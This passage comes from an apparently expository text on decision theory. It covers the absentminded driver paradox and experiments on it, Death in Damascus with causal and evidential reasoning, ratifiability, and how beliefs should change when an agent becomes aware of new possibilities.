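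Those bets support the 80 per cent, but not the choice of 0.53. A driver who counts visits and uses the single-deviation check also gives the dangerous area a probability of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, so he refuses the same bet and still follows the 2/3 plan. Over 900 trips, changing from 2/3 to 0.53 would lower his total from 1,200 to about 1,148. The change would raise his average per visit only because he would make about 125 fewer visits, and a driver who is paid once per trip has no reason to want a higher average per visit. A defender of 0.53 can reply that the driver should use 2/3 if he has to fix his choice in the bar and 0.53 if he chooses on the road, because he has different evidence at the two times. But the starting point for the driver's update is also doubtful, since he never considered the two periods equally likely and knew in the bar that neither had begun.

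The conflict disappears if we instead take absentmindedness to mean that the driver sometimes passes an exit without noticing it. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he will miss only the first exit and a 0.1 chance that he will miss both. Planning to leave when he sees an exit is then worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3, and planning to continue is worth 1. When he sees an exit, he learns that he will not miss both, and leaving is worth 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. He still prefers to leave, because the possibility he ruled out would have taken him to the motel under either plan. This interpretation is coherent, but the original driver sees every exit he reaches and then forgets it.

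Even if the original driver learns nothing at an exit, he knows less there than he did in the bar, because he is no longer certain that he has not already passed an exit. He loses this certainty even at the first exit, where he has nothing yet to forget, just as the traveller from the mountains lost his at the gate of Shangri-La without losing a memory. The driver's case therefore doesn't require us to count the mere need to act among the things that can give an agent new reasons. Losing track of where he is gives him a reason to recalculate, and whether he then has a reason to change his plan depends on how much of his future behaviour he can change.

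### Drivers in the laboratory

*Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (Levati, Uhl and Zultan, 2013) is an experimental study that compares what people plan in problems like the driver's with what they do at the exits. Two of the researchers had mothers who often couldn't remember whether they had taken that day's blood pressure pill.

Two earlier experiments had left this comparison open. Huck and Müller (2002) had pairs of participants act as the two agents in Gilboa's version. After repeated play, pairs learned to have one member continue and the other leave, but the researchers didn't ask anyone for a plan. Deck and Sarangi (2009) made individuals absentminded by showing them many maps, giving them five seconds for each choice and adding a matching task. Participants left more often than the best plan prescribes. But when Deck and Sarangi asked for plans, participants could choose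 only "exit" or "continue" for both exits together, which ruled out a fresh random choice at each. Suppose leaving at the first exit pays 1, leaving at the second pays 5 and continuing past both pays 2. The best plan participants could choose is then "continue", which pays 2, while continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit pays 2.33 on average.

Levati and colleagues let participants randomise in the same way at both stages. Participants filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from it. In the planning stage, they filled one urn per map, which served for both exits. In the action stage, each map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and they filled an urn each time. The maps showed 14 sets of payoffs in four colours, and the researchers added some extra maps to make these harder to remember. In ten of the 14 sets, the second exit paid the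 most, as it does for the driver. The researchers tested 144 students in Jena, who earned an average of €35.40.

The action stage had two versions. In one, a map's first appearance stood for the first exit and its second appearance for the second, so participants could tell which exit they were at only by remembering whether they had already seen the map. In the other, the computer assigned the two choices to the exits at random, so even someone with a perfect memory could not know which exit a choice applied to. Half of the participants in each version also guessed which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

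One set of payoffs was 0, 40 and 10, which are ten times the driver's payoffs, so the best plan is still to continue 67 per cent of the time.

| Version of the action stage | Planned chance of continuing | Chance of continuing chosen at the exits |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory, no guesses | 77% | 53% |
| Own memory, with guesses | 78% | 44% |
| Random assignment, no guesses | 80% | 76% |
| Random assignment, with guesses | 74% | 69% |

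Participants were on average less likely to continue at the exits than they had planned, for all ten sets of payoffs in all four versions. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in 37 of the 40 comparisons. Overall, the chance of continuing fell to 69 per cent of its planned level when participants relied on memory, and to 85 per cent when the computer assigned the exits at random.

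The gap is in the direction that Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts. With these payoffs, the time-consistent plan is again to continue with probability 4/9, or 44 per cent. One row of the table matches this figure, but probably by coincidence, since the other three do not. The larger gap among participants who relied on memory could partly reflect real memories of the first appearance, although Levati and colleagues estimate that these changed choices by only two or three percentage points. Participants could also work out that later maps were more likely to be second appearances, and they did become less likely to continue as the session went on. Random assignment removes both influences, so the smaller gap is better evidence. But everyone in that group also completed the planning stage first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed.

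Participants also seem to have acted partly as if their guess about the exit were correct, which could explain their choices. Because assignment was random, a guess was no better than calling a coin toss. Yet for the driver's payoffs, participants chose a 75 per cent chance of continuing when they guessed that they were at the first exit, and 59 per cent when they guessed the second. Neither Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation nor the single-deviation check justifies this difference.

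The same thing seems to have happened with payoffs that create no paradox. Leaving at the first exit paid 50, leaving at the second paid 10 and passing both paid 30. Leaving is the best choice both when planning and at an exit, and participants planned only a 2 per cent chance of continuing. At the exits, they raised that chance to 23 per cent, which would make sense only if they had already passed the first exit.

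## Choices that are themselves evidence

Without a coin to flip, the absentminded driver can't keep to either a plan to continue or a plan to leave, because each plan gives him a reason to do the opposite. An agent with a perfect memory can be in the same position if her choice is evidence about something that happened before she made it.

### What an act causes and what it indicates

People who go to hospital are more likely to be ill than people who stay at home, but going there doesn't make them ill. An act can therefore be a sign of something it doesn't cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, decision theorists weight an act's possible outcomes by probabilities that depend on the act, and in causal decision theory this dependence is causal, not merely evidential. In evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed,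 an act's value is how good the news would be if the agent learned that she was performing it.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal expected utility of an act A as

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) u(A, K).

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Evidential decision theory replaces P(K) with P(K | A), the probability of K given that she performs A. The two theories give the same result for Ines, because she learns nothing about whether customers will like her kettle by deciding to launch it. Their results can differ when an agent's choice is correlated with the dependency hypotheses.

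### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Death in Damascus* goes on to describe a version in which Death works from an appointment book, and the man dies only if he is in the city it names.

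Suppose Leila meets Death in Damascus and knows that the book is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city people end up in. Escaping is worth 10 to her and dying 0, and travelling to Aleppo reduces either value by 1. Let p be her credence that she will go. The probability that the book lists Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. If she reasons causally, going is worth 10(0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 = 8 − 8p, and staying is worth 10(0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p.

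| Leila's credence that she will go | Value of going to Aleppo | Value of staying in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 3 |
| 7/16 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |

This decision problem is unstable because each option becomes less attractive to Leila as she leans towards it. Death wrote the book before she began to deliberate, so her leanings are only evidence of what he wrote, and she doesn't think they affect where he goes.

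According to Piccione and Rubinstein's principle, someone who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless her information or preferences have changed. But choosing a plan changes Leila's information. If she starts out thinking she will probably go, staying looks better, so she plans to stay. Then she thinks Death is probably in Damascus, and her plan already fails the check.

### The evidential verdict

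An evidential reasoner would stay. If Leila stays, she has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, so staying is worth 1. If she goes, she has the same chance but has paid for the journey, so going is worth 0. These values already include the evidence each act would give her about the book, so they don't depend on p, and she will still want to stay after she has decided to.

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reaches the same verdict for a merchant if Death is never wrong, because the trip can then only add a small cost. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) also considers a perfect predictor, with a fare of $1,000, and says that one should obviously stay. It objects that a causal reasoner who wants to leave because he expects to stay is assuming Death can predict everything he does except this last decision.

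A causal reasoner can answer that the book's entry is already fixed. If the entry is probably "Damascus", then going to Aleppo would probably save Leila's life. Of a hundred people who stay, about ninety die, and every one of them would have lived by going. The evidential reasoner points out that of a hundred people who go, about ninety also die, and all hundred have paid for the journey. Both descriptions are correct, but the theories differ over whether Leila should compare what would happen to her under each act with the entry held fixed, or how people who perform each act tend to fare.

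Evidential and causal reasoning may still agree if Leila can observe what Death based the prediction on. Suppose Death read her inclination last night, and she can feel that inclination herself. Philosophers call this feeling a tickle. Once she knows how strongly she is inclined to go, going gives her no further evidence about the book. The evidential values then equal the causal ones, 8 − 8p and 1 + 8p, and the evidential reasoner faces the same instability. If the prediction matches her final act more closely than her inclination does, the act is still evidence about the book, and staying is still the evidential choice.

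Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that critics think earlier attempts to reconcile the two theories in this way failed, but that a recent model of deliberation by Simon Huttegger does reconcile their prescriptions. Khan extends that model. In Leila's case, agreement between the theories would not by itself solve the problem, because both would leave her moving between the same two options.

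### Deliberation as repeated revision

Skyrms modelled such movement in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent begins with some credence about what she will do, calculates the value of each option, and raises her credence that she will choose the better one. She treats the new credence as evidence and calculates again.

One of his rules says how far she should move. Let G be the amount by which the better option exceeds the average value of her options, weighted by her present credences. Her new credence in the better option is

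(k × old credence + G) / (k + G),

where a larger k makes her more cautious. Suppose Leila starts with a credence of 0.1 that she will go, and k is 10. Going is worth 7.2 and staying 1.8, so her weighted average is 2.34 and G is 4.86. Her new credence is (1 + 4.86)/14.86, or about 0.39. Two more rounds take it to 0.42 and then 0.43. It approaches 7/16, where both options are worth 4.5 and she has no reason to move further. If she starts at 0.9, she approaches the same point from above.

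At this equilibrium, Leila's credences about her own conduct give her no reason to revise them. This falls short of having a plan that passes the check, because she has not decided on either city. She might also skip deliberating. If she can foresee that it will bring her to 7/16, then by the reasoning behind Reflection it seems she should start there.

Defenders of causal decision theory do not see her indecision as a fault in the theory. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* applies Skyrms's dynamics to Death in Damascus and concludes that instability is fascinating but not a difficulty. Joyce likewise holds that the theory gives correct answers even when the agent is sure to regret whatever she does. On this view, Leila should use all the evidence her deliberation gives her before she acts. If both cities then look equally good, she may pick either, though she will regret her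 choice as soon as she mounts the camel.

Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case makes this permissiveness harder to accept. A woman is thinking of shooting a tyrant. She is normally a good shot, but a certain brain lesion makes people more likely to attempt a shooting like this and more likely to miss. Suppose that if she shoots, she will miss if and only if she has the lesion. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and doing nothing 0. If p is her credence that she will shoot, and her probability of having the lesion is 0.1 + 0.8p, then the expected value of shooting is 8 − 16p.

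At first, she is confident that she will not shoot, so shooting seems worth nearly 8. Egan argued that causal decision theory wrongly tells her to shoot. A defender can answer that she should not act on these initial beliefs, because becoming inclined to shoot is evidence that she will miss. Her deliberation ends at p = 1/2, where shooting and doing nothing are both worth 0. The theory then no longer recommends shooting, but it still permits it. Someone who thinks she clearly should not shoot will say the theory needs to rule it out.

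An equilibrium could guide Leila's conduct if a device acted on it for her. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz suggests tossing a coin, provided Death cannot predict the toss. A fair coin gives Leila an even chance of escaping, whatever is written in the book, which is worth 5. She makes the journey half the time, which subtracts 0.5 on average, so the toss is worth 4.5. An evidential reasoner would prefer this to staying, which is worth 1.

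The travel cost can make even the decision to toss a coin unstable. If Leila has decided to toss it and thinks the book is equally likely to name either city, she does better to stay without tossing, which is worth 5. She will be content to toss only if she thinks the chance that the book names Aleppo is 0.45, because staying and going are then both worth 4.5. A coin also won't help if Death can predict how it lands.

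### Ratifiability

Jeffrey tried to get better advice from evidential theory by adding a test called ratifiability. To apply it, an agent supposes that she has decided on an option but not yet acted. The option is ratifiable if carrying out the decision still looks at least as good as any alternative. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept that Jeffrey introduced into the theory of individual decision, and explains that Jeffrey's system aimed to handle dependence between states and acts without causal notions.

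Suppose Death's prediction follows Leila's decision, so that if she decides on one city but goes to the other by mistake, she will probably escape.

| Leila has decided to | Value of then staying | Value of then going |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 8 |
| Go | 9 | 0 |

Neither option is ratifiable, so the test gives Leila no advice, but she still has to either stay or go tomorrow. A graded test could compare how much she would prefer to depart from each decision. She would gain 7 by departing from a decision to stay and 9 by departing from a decision to go, so the graded test favours staying. It needs its own justification, however, because the original test was meant to find options that the agent would not want to depart from at all.

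The test can also approve a poor option. Suppose Leila can give herself up to Death that evening in exchange for a small favour worth 0.8. If the book predicts that she will, Death posts assistants in both cities and she can't escape. The book is again right 90 per cent of the time. When it is wrong about someone who gives herself up, it names each city half the time, and when it is wrong about someone who chooses a city, it names the other city. If Leila has decided to give herself up, staying is worth only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and going is worth −0.5, so giving herself up is the only ratifiable option. Yet staying in Damascus is worth 1 even after she has decided on it, and a causal reasoner who is undecided between the two cities values both at 4.5.

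Skyrms's dynamics can avoid that result. If Leila starts out almost certain that she will choose one of the cities, she ends up undecided between them. But if she starts out sure that she will give herself up, she has no reason to change her mind. When a problem has several equilibria, the agent's starting point can determine which one she reaches, and it is unclear why an arbitrary first guess about what she will do should matter so much.

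Another objection is that the test's result depends on whether Death's book predicts what Leila decides or what she does, even if nobody ever slips and the two predictions always agree. Suppose the book predicts what she does. If she has decided to stay but slips and goes, the book probably says "Aleppo". Going is then worth 0 after either decision, and staying is worth 1, so staying is ratifiable after all.

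### When two choices don't add up

Leila's problem also affects plans with more than one stage. Suppose that when she arrives in Aleppo, a moneylender will offer her a bet payable to her family. It is worth 1 to her if Death is in Aleppo and costs her 2 if he is not. In Damascus, at her equilibrium of 7/16, she thinks there is a 0.45 chance that Death will be in Aleppo. A causal reasoner therefore values the bet at 0.45 − 1.1 = −0.65 and, if she plans to go, plans to refuse it. Once she is in Aleppo, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that Death is there too. The bet is now worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so she accepts it.

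Leila has forgotten nothing, her preferences have not changed, and she maximises expected utility by the causal formula. The earlier proof that the best plan passes the check does not apply to her because it required her beliefs to fit the plan. In a decision tree where chance fills in the book first, with a 0.45 probability of "Aleppo", a plan to go takes her to Aleppo whatever is written, so she should learn nothing about the book by arriving. But Leila has learned which city she chose, and her choice is strong evidence of what Death wrote.

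An evidential reasoner who considers going will use 0.9 from the beginning, so she values the bet at 0.7 both in Damascus and in Aleppo. A critic of causal theory can say that the causal reasoner's separate acts fail to combine into the plan she thought best. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses the principle that separate acts should combine in this way, and grants that it can fail when an agent's preferences change between choices or when her beliefs change in strange ways. It still finds Newcomb Insurance puzzling, because the conditions under which one might expect the principle to hold appear to be met there. A causal reasoner can reply that new evidence about Death is a good reason for Leila to change her mind about the bet, even though the evidence is her own conduct.

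### The driver without a coin

*Lost memories and useless coins* (Schwarz 2015) treats the absentminded driver's problem as an unstable decision problem combined with the Sleeping Beauty problem. When the driver reaches an exit, his choice at the other exit corresponds to Death's book. He can't affect that choice now, but what he does now is evidence about it.

Suppose he has no coin and is certain that he makes the same choice at both exits, an assumption Schwarz calls uniformity. Let c be his credence that he continues. He considers three possibilities.

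| Where the driver is | Probability | Payoff if he continues | Payoff if he leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit, and he would leave at the second | 1 − c | 4 | 0 |
| First exit, and he would continue at the second | c/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second exit | c/2 | 1 | 4 |

If he reasons causally, continuing is worth 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c, and leaving is worth 2c. These are equal at c = 4/5, so he has reason to continue below this cut-off and to leave above it. If he treats his choices at the two exits as independent, the cut-off is 2/3, as it was when Aumann and colleagues held the other exit fixed. Uniformity raises the cut-off because, for any c below 1, it makes the driver less confident that he has reached the second exit. At c = 2/3, for example, he gives the second exit a probability of 1/3, compared with 2/5 under independence. At either cut-off, both actions are worth 1.6.

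So 2/3 is a chance that the driver can put into effect at each exit if he has a coin, but only a degree of confidence about what he will do if he doesn't. That confidence doesn't determine how he should act, just as 7/16 didn't determine which city Leila should choose. Schwarz adds that Skyrms's simple models do not describe how the driver could reach his equilibrium. As the driver changes his mind, he must also revise his beliefs about which exit he is at, and his deliberation can make his choices at the two exits less alike.

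The evidential driver, by contrast, continues, as he planned in the bar. If he leaves, he can infer that he is at the first exit, since he would already have left if he were at the second. He will therefore get 0. If he continues, he can infer that he continues at both exits and will get 1.

### The driver with a coin

Schwarz finds that the four combinations of decision theory and rule for self-locating belief lead to different solutions when the driver can choose a coin with any bias towards continuing. A thirder counts visits to exits, and a halfer counts whole journeys. The table gives the solutions, including those for halfers from Schwarz's earlier draft.

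| Decision theory | Belief rule | Chance of continuing at an exit | Value at the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Thirder | About 0.53 | About 1.67 |
| Evidential | Halfer | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Causal | Thirder | 2/3 | 1.6 |
| Causal | Halfer | No stable coin | No stable value |

The evidential thirder takes his choice of coin as evidence both of what he will do at the next exit and of whether he has already passed one, so he abandons the plan he made in the bar. The evidential halfer values every coin as he did in the bar, so he keeps his plan. The causal thirder also keeps his plan, but only because every coin is worth 1.6 to him when he is certain that he uses the 2/3 coin.

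The causal halfer has a stranger problem. If a halfer tosses a coin with bias b, he believes that, if he is at the first exit, the chance that it will make him continue is only b/(2 − b). This is why the halfer following the 2/3 plan expected to continue from there only half the time. A coin that always lands on "continue" keeps its full effect, because 1/(2 − 1) is 1. As Schwarz shows in the draft, whatever coin this driver expects to use, his best option is either to continue for certain or to leave for certain. If he expects to use the 2/3 coin, using it is worth 4/3 to him, while continuing for certain is worth 5/3. But once he expects to continue for certain, leaving is better, because it is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. Once he expects to leave, continuing is better, because it is worth 4 and leaving is worth nothing.

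He can still reach an equilibrium by staying undecided between the two extremes. If he is sure that his choices match and is 80 per cent confident that he will continue for certain, both extremes are worth 1.6 by the same reasoning, while a fair coin is worth only 1.4. Randomising helped the driver in the bar, but at the exit it now looks worse than either extreme.

Schwarz thinks Piccione and Rubinstein got 1/3 because they applied evidential theory only partly. They assumed that a driver who picks a new coin will also use it at the next exit, but they kept the probability of being at the first exit fixed at 0.6. Their calculation does suit a causal reasoner whose present choice controls the next exit but can't change the previous one, like the driver who can type N to install a new program.

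### What forgetting explains, and what it does not

Leila remembers everything, so a problem can be unstable without forgetting, and forgetting does not always make a problem unstable. Greta has to press matching buttons in two rooms. The more confident she is that she presses left in the other room, the better left looks in this one, so she can settle on the worse of two plans. The driver wants to act differently at the two exits, so leaning toward one action makes the other look better. In both cases, forgetting leaves the agent uncertain about another of its own choices, and the payoffs determine whether evidence that it takes an action there makes the same action look better or worse here.

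In all four combinations, the driver at an exit has lost track of where he is. The causal thirder still has no reason to change his plan, though its value rises from 1.33 to 1.6. The evidential halfer has no reason to change his plan either, and its value stays the same. So losing track of the exit makes the driver's plan fail only when he takes his own choice into account in certain ways.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that some strange outcomes arise because an agent with imperfect recall finds it hard to coordinate with its past and future selves, at least if it reasons causally, so the belief rule is not always to blame. De se beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. The difficulty disappears if the agent's total payoff is the sum of what it earns on each occasion. A causal thirder then always maximises the expected total, but a causal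 halfer sometimes does not. Bets offered to Sleeping Beauty each time she wakes add up in this way, but the driver's payoffs do not, because continuing at the first exit is worth 4 or 1 depending on what he does at the second.

One could choose between the four combinations by asking which of them support the plan made in the bar. Later work, including *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), pairs causal theory with a general form of thirding and evidential theory with a form of halfing, the two pairings that keep 2/3. But this means adopting a belief rule for its effect on a plan, and there are other grounds for choosing one. According to Schwarz in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, the answer depends on whether rational belief must be constrained by one's earlier beliefs. If it must, halfing is the more plausible rule, and if only present evidence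 matters, thirding follows. A driver who accepts the constraint for reasons like those in Shangri-La, and who also reasons causally, has no stable way to use any of the coins they are carrying when they reach an exit.

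## Information the plan did not provide for

Leila keeps changing her mind about what Death has written, but she knows from the start which cities the book might name. People often plan without thinking of everything that could happen or everything they could do. Hanna's plan, for example, had no instruction for a landslip and a bus strike. Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for discovering a possibility one had not thought of.

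### A venue that was not in the tree

Marta sells refreshments at a summer festival and has to book her equipment in the spring. She thinks the organisers will choose either the park, with probability 0.6, or the town hall, with probability 0.4. An ice-cream van is worth 10 to her in the park and 0 in the hall, and a coffee cart is worth 4 in the park and 6 in the hall. The van's expected utility is 6 and the cart's is 4.8, so she plans to book the van. Then a neighbour asks what she will do if the festival is on the beach. The van would sink into the sand, an outcome she values at −20, while the cart would be worth 5.

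The test for time consistency compares ways of continuing from a point in the tree, and Marta's tree has no point at which the festival might be on the beach. Ines knew before her survey what she would want to do after a positive report, but Marta had no preference about what to do if the beach was a possible venue, so she has no earlier preference to keep or reverse. The proof that the best plan passes the test doesn't help either, because at the start Marta could not have chosen a plan that included the beach.

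We also cannot apply the test from the case of Hanna's knee, because telling Marta about the beach earlier would have given her a different decision problem. Her answer would show what she would have planned, not what she did plan.

A new option is easier to deal with than a new venue, because Marta doesn't have to give it a probability and adjust her old ones. Suppose the neighbour mentions only a pancake stand, worth 7 in the park and 5 in the hall. Its expected utility is 6.2, so Marta should book it. She still ranks the van above the cart, and her old plan was the best of the options she knew about.

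### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If Marta gives the beach a probability of 0.2, she should divide the remaining 0.8 between the park and the hall in their old ratio of three to two.

| Venue | Probability before | Probability after | Van | Cart |
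|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.6 | 0.48 | 10 | 4 |
| Hall | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 | 6 |
| Beach | not considered | 0.2 | −20 | 5 |

The van is now worth 4.8 − 4 = 0.8, and the cart is worth 1.92 + 1.92 + 1 = 4.84, so she should book the cart.

The rule gets its name from running Bayesian updating backwards. If the organisers later rule out the beach, Bayes's rule returns Marta's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Karni and Vierø defend reverse Bayesianism by assuming that the agent's preferences, conditional on the old possibilities, don't change just because the list has grown. This lets Marta partly replace the missing test by asking whether she would still follow her plan if the beach were ruled out. She would, by 6 to 4.8, so the discovery doesn't undermine her earlier reasoning about the park and the hall, even though she should now act differently.

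The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, as Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. If Marta assigns probability q to the beach, the van is worth 6 − 26q and the cart 4.8 + 0.2q. The cart is better if q is above about 0.046, so a rough estimate may be enough for her.

A discovery can also show that something previously considered possible never was. For example, the neighbour might add that the town hall has closed for repairs. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theory so that a discovery can eliminate some of the old states.

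### When the discovery is itself evidence

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule holds only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to warm friendship, and this change does not seem irrational.

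The rule can also fail when a discovery only divides the old possibilities more finely. Philosophers call this refinement, whereas adding a venue is expansion. In another of their examples, you don't know whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you consider them equally likely. Then you realise that some films use harder language than others. You put the chance of easy language at 0.8 because the cinema's owner has simple tastes. If you also think that 70 per cent of easy films and 30 per cent of hard ones are thrillers, the chance of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

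A defender of the rule might say that you knew about the owner's tastes all along and are only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you could not have made the inference until you thought of language as something that makes films easy or hard. Another defence splits the change into two steps: you first add the new possibility, keeping the old ratios intact, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps to justify the second.

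One could adopt a weaker rule that requires your old probabilities to return if you rule out everything new. This works for the surprise party, because your suspicion can return in full if you learn that nobody is planning one. It doesn't work for the film, because every film has either easy or hard language. There is nothing new to rule out, so the weaker rule would forbid any change to your probabilities.

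### Two cases with the same form

Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* presents a more serious difficulty for any formal repair. You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. It seems reasonable to lower your probability for each man to, say, 0.4 and give the other tenant 0.2. Your probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

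Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If you followed the same pattern, you would lower the probability of heads to 0.4, which is absurd for a fair coin. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the probability you give Stonehenge should come only from the lion's.

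Before the discovery, your probabilities in the two cases had the same structure, with "tenant" equivalent to "Bob" in one and "tails" equivalent to "lion" in the other, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give the right answer in both. If we apply the fixed-ratio rule to every pair of old propositions, "tenant" and "Bob" must remain equally likely, which leaves the other tenant with zero probability.

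Marta's festival could resemble either case. If the organisers choose from a single list of venues, she can reasonably keep the old ratio between the park and the hall. If they first decide whether to be indoors or outdoors, the beach's probability should come only from the park's. If she gives the beach a probability of 0.2, the cart is better either way. But if she gives it only 0.04, keeping the old ratio makes the van better, at 4.96 to the cart's 4.81, while taking the whole 0.04 from the park makes the cart better, at 4.84 to the van's 4.80. So she needs to know something about how the organisers choose that she can't get from her two original probabilities.

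Mahtani concludes that people already have attitudes towards many possibilities they have not consciously considered. If you were visiting Bob for the first time, finding another tenant in his small flat would hardly surprise you, but it would astonish you if you had stayed there many times. These dispositions could explain why the same probabilities should change in different ways. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead separates the change in what an agent is aware of from the extension of her beliefs to cover it. He argues that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can state a rule for extending beliefs.

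Schipper finds that even slight doubt about the original probabilities can make an agent appear to break the rule. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that two states are equally likely and 10 per cent confident that the first is twice as likely as the second. She acts on the hypothesis she considers most probable, so she treats the states as equally likely. A discovery then divides her first hypothesis into ten versions with a probability of 0.09 each, but leaves the second at 0.10. She now acts on the second, so the ratio of the first state's probability to the second's changes from one to two. If she instead averaged over all the hypotheses, as expected utility requires, this split would not affect the ratio.

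### Leaving room for something else

Marta could have given some probability from the start to "somewhere else", which philosophers call a catch-all proposition. When she later thinks of the beach, she only has to divide "somewhere else" into the beach and whatever remains, so she never has to enlarge her set of possibilities. Reflection supports including a catch-all if she expects to discover new possibilities. If she is certain now that the festival will be in the park or the hall, but expects to become less certain, she has reason to reconsider her present belief.

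Critics ask how an agent could decide what probability to give a catch-all proposition, "everything else", when she cannot describe its content. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that "everything else" has a clear meaning for someone who cannot survey all the possibilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that these worries do not justify rejecting catch-alls, and that orthodox Bayesianism can treat all awareness growth as an increase in the agent's ability to tell possibilities apart.

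To guide action, a catch-all needs a payoff as well as a probability. Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a theory of agents who assign a likelihood to discovering unknown consequences and a utility to consequences they cannot yet imagine. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) contrasts an agent who knows her model may be incomplete with one who is certain her current beliefs include the truth, even though she has had to abandon her beliefs several times before.

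### Trees that grow

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) extends Hammond's earlier argument for expected utility to agents who can't draw the whole decision tree. When a branch becomes too complicated to analyse, the agent cuts it off and puts in its place her estimate of the expected utility that a full analysis would have found. Some chess programs similarly evaluate a position by averaging the results of many randomised continuations.

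A tree becomes "enlivened" when the agent adds a new set of branches at the end of an old one, or inserts a chance event partway along it that might divert her onto a new branch. She may know so little about the new branch that she gives it only a number.

Suppose that something Marta had not thought of disrupted two of her last twenty festivals. Before the neighbour mentions the beach, she could add a branch for surprises with probability 0.1. She values that branch at 4 with the cart, which she can wheel almost anywhere, and at −8 with the van. The van is then worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.8 = 4.6 and the cart 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.4 = 4.72, so she books the cart even though she has not thought of the beach.

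After each decision, the agent discards the branches she can no longer reach, adds whatever she has since thought of, and maximises expected utility again. Hammond illustrates this with Odysseus. Earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past the Sirens' island and a long one around it. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus about the deadly singing, then suggests blocking the crew's ears with wax and, finally, tying him to the mast. Each piece of advice changes the decision tree, and the last adds an option better than any he had before.

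Hammond gives the chess champion Vladimir Kramnik as an example of someone who did not revise his tree. In a game against the program Deep Fritz, Kramnik moved his queen and allowed checkmate on the next move. He had worked out that line of play five moves earlier and rechecked it repeatedly. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had become fixed on his old plan, though Kramnik said he could not explain the mistake.

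The procedure guarantees dynamic consistency only in a limited sense. Within any one version of the tree, the agent maximises expected utility, so her best plan passes the usual check. Across versions, Hammond obtains consistency "by construction", because he counts only what the agent does at each point, not what she previously intended to do there. Even an agent who abandons a plan every week could therefore meet the condition. She can use the procedure to choose with the tree she has now, but it does not guarantee that she will be glad of the choice once the tree has grown.

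The result also depends on the values estimated at the cuts. If Marta had valued a surprise with the van at −6 instead of −8, she would have booked the van, by 4.8 to 4.72. Hammond acknowledges that his theory does not ensure that such estimates are justified, and that we can say nothing about a surprise for which the agent has made no allowance. His trees satisfy the fixed-ratio rule, because ruling out the new branches restores the old probabilities. He accepts that Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples reveal a limit on the kinds of belief change his trees can represent.

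### Keeping options open

An agent who expects surprises has a reason to prefer actions she can undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that we should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to reflect the options it removes. If we build too little now, we can build more later, but we may never be able to restore a landscape we have built over.

Suppose Marta can pay a fee to postpone her booking until June, and the organisers will not announce the venue until July. In her original tree, postponing is worth nothing, because she expects to learn nothing before June. Once she adds the branch for surprises, postponing can be worth paying for. If she would discover any surprise by June, she could book the cart if there was one and the van if there wasn't. Postponing would then be worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, compared with 4.72 for booking the cart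 now, so she should pay up to 1.08. If she would discover only half of the surprises by June, postponing is worth 5.2, and she should pay no more than 0.48. She must also consider whether the van and the cart will both still be available.

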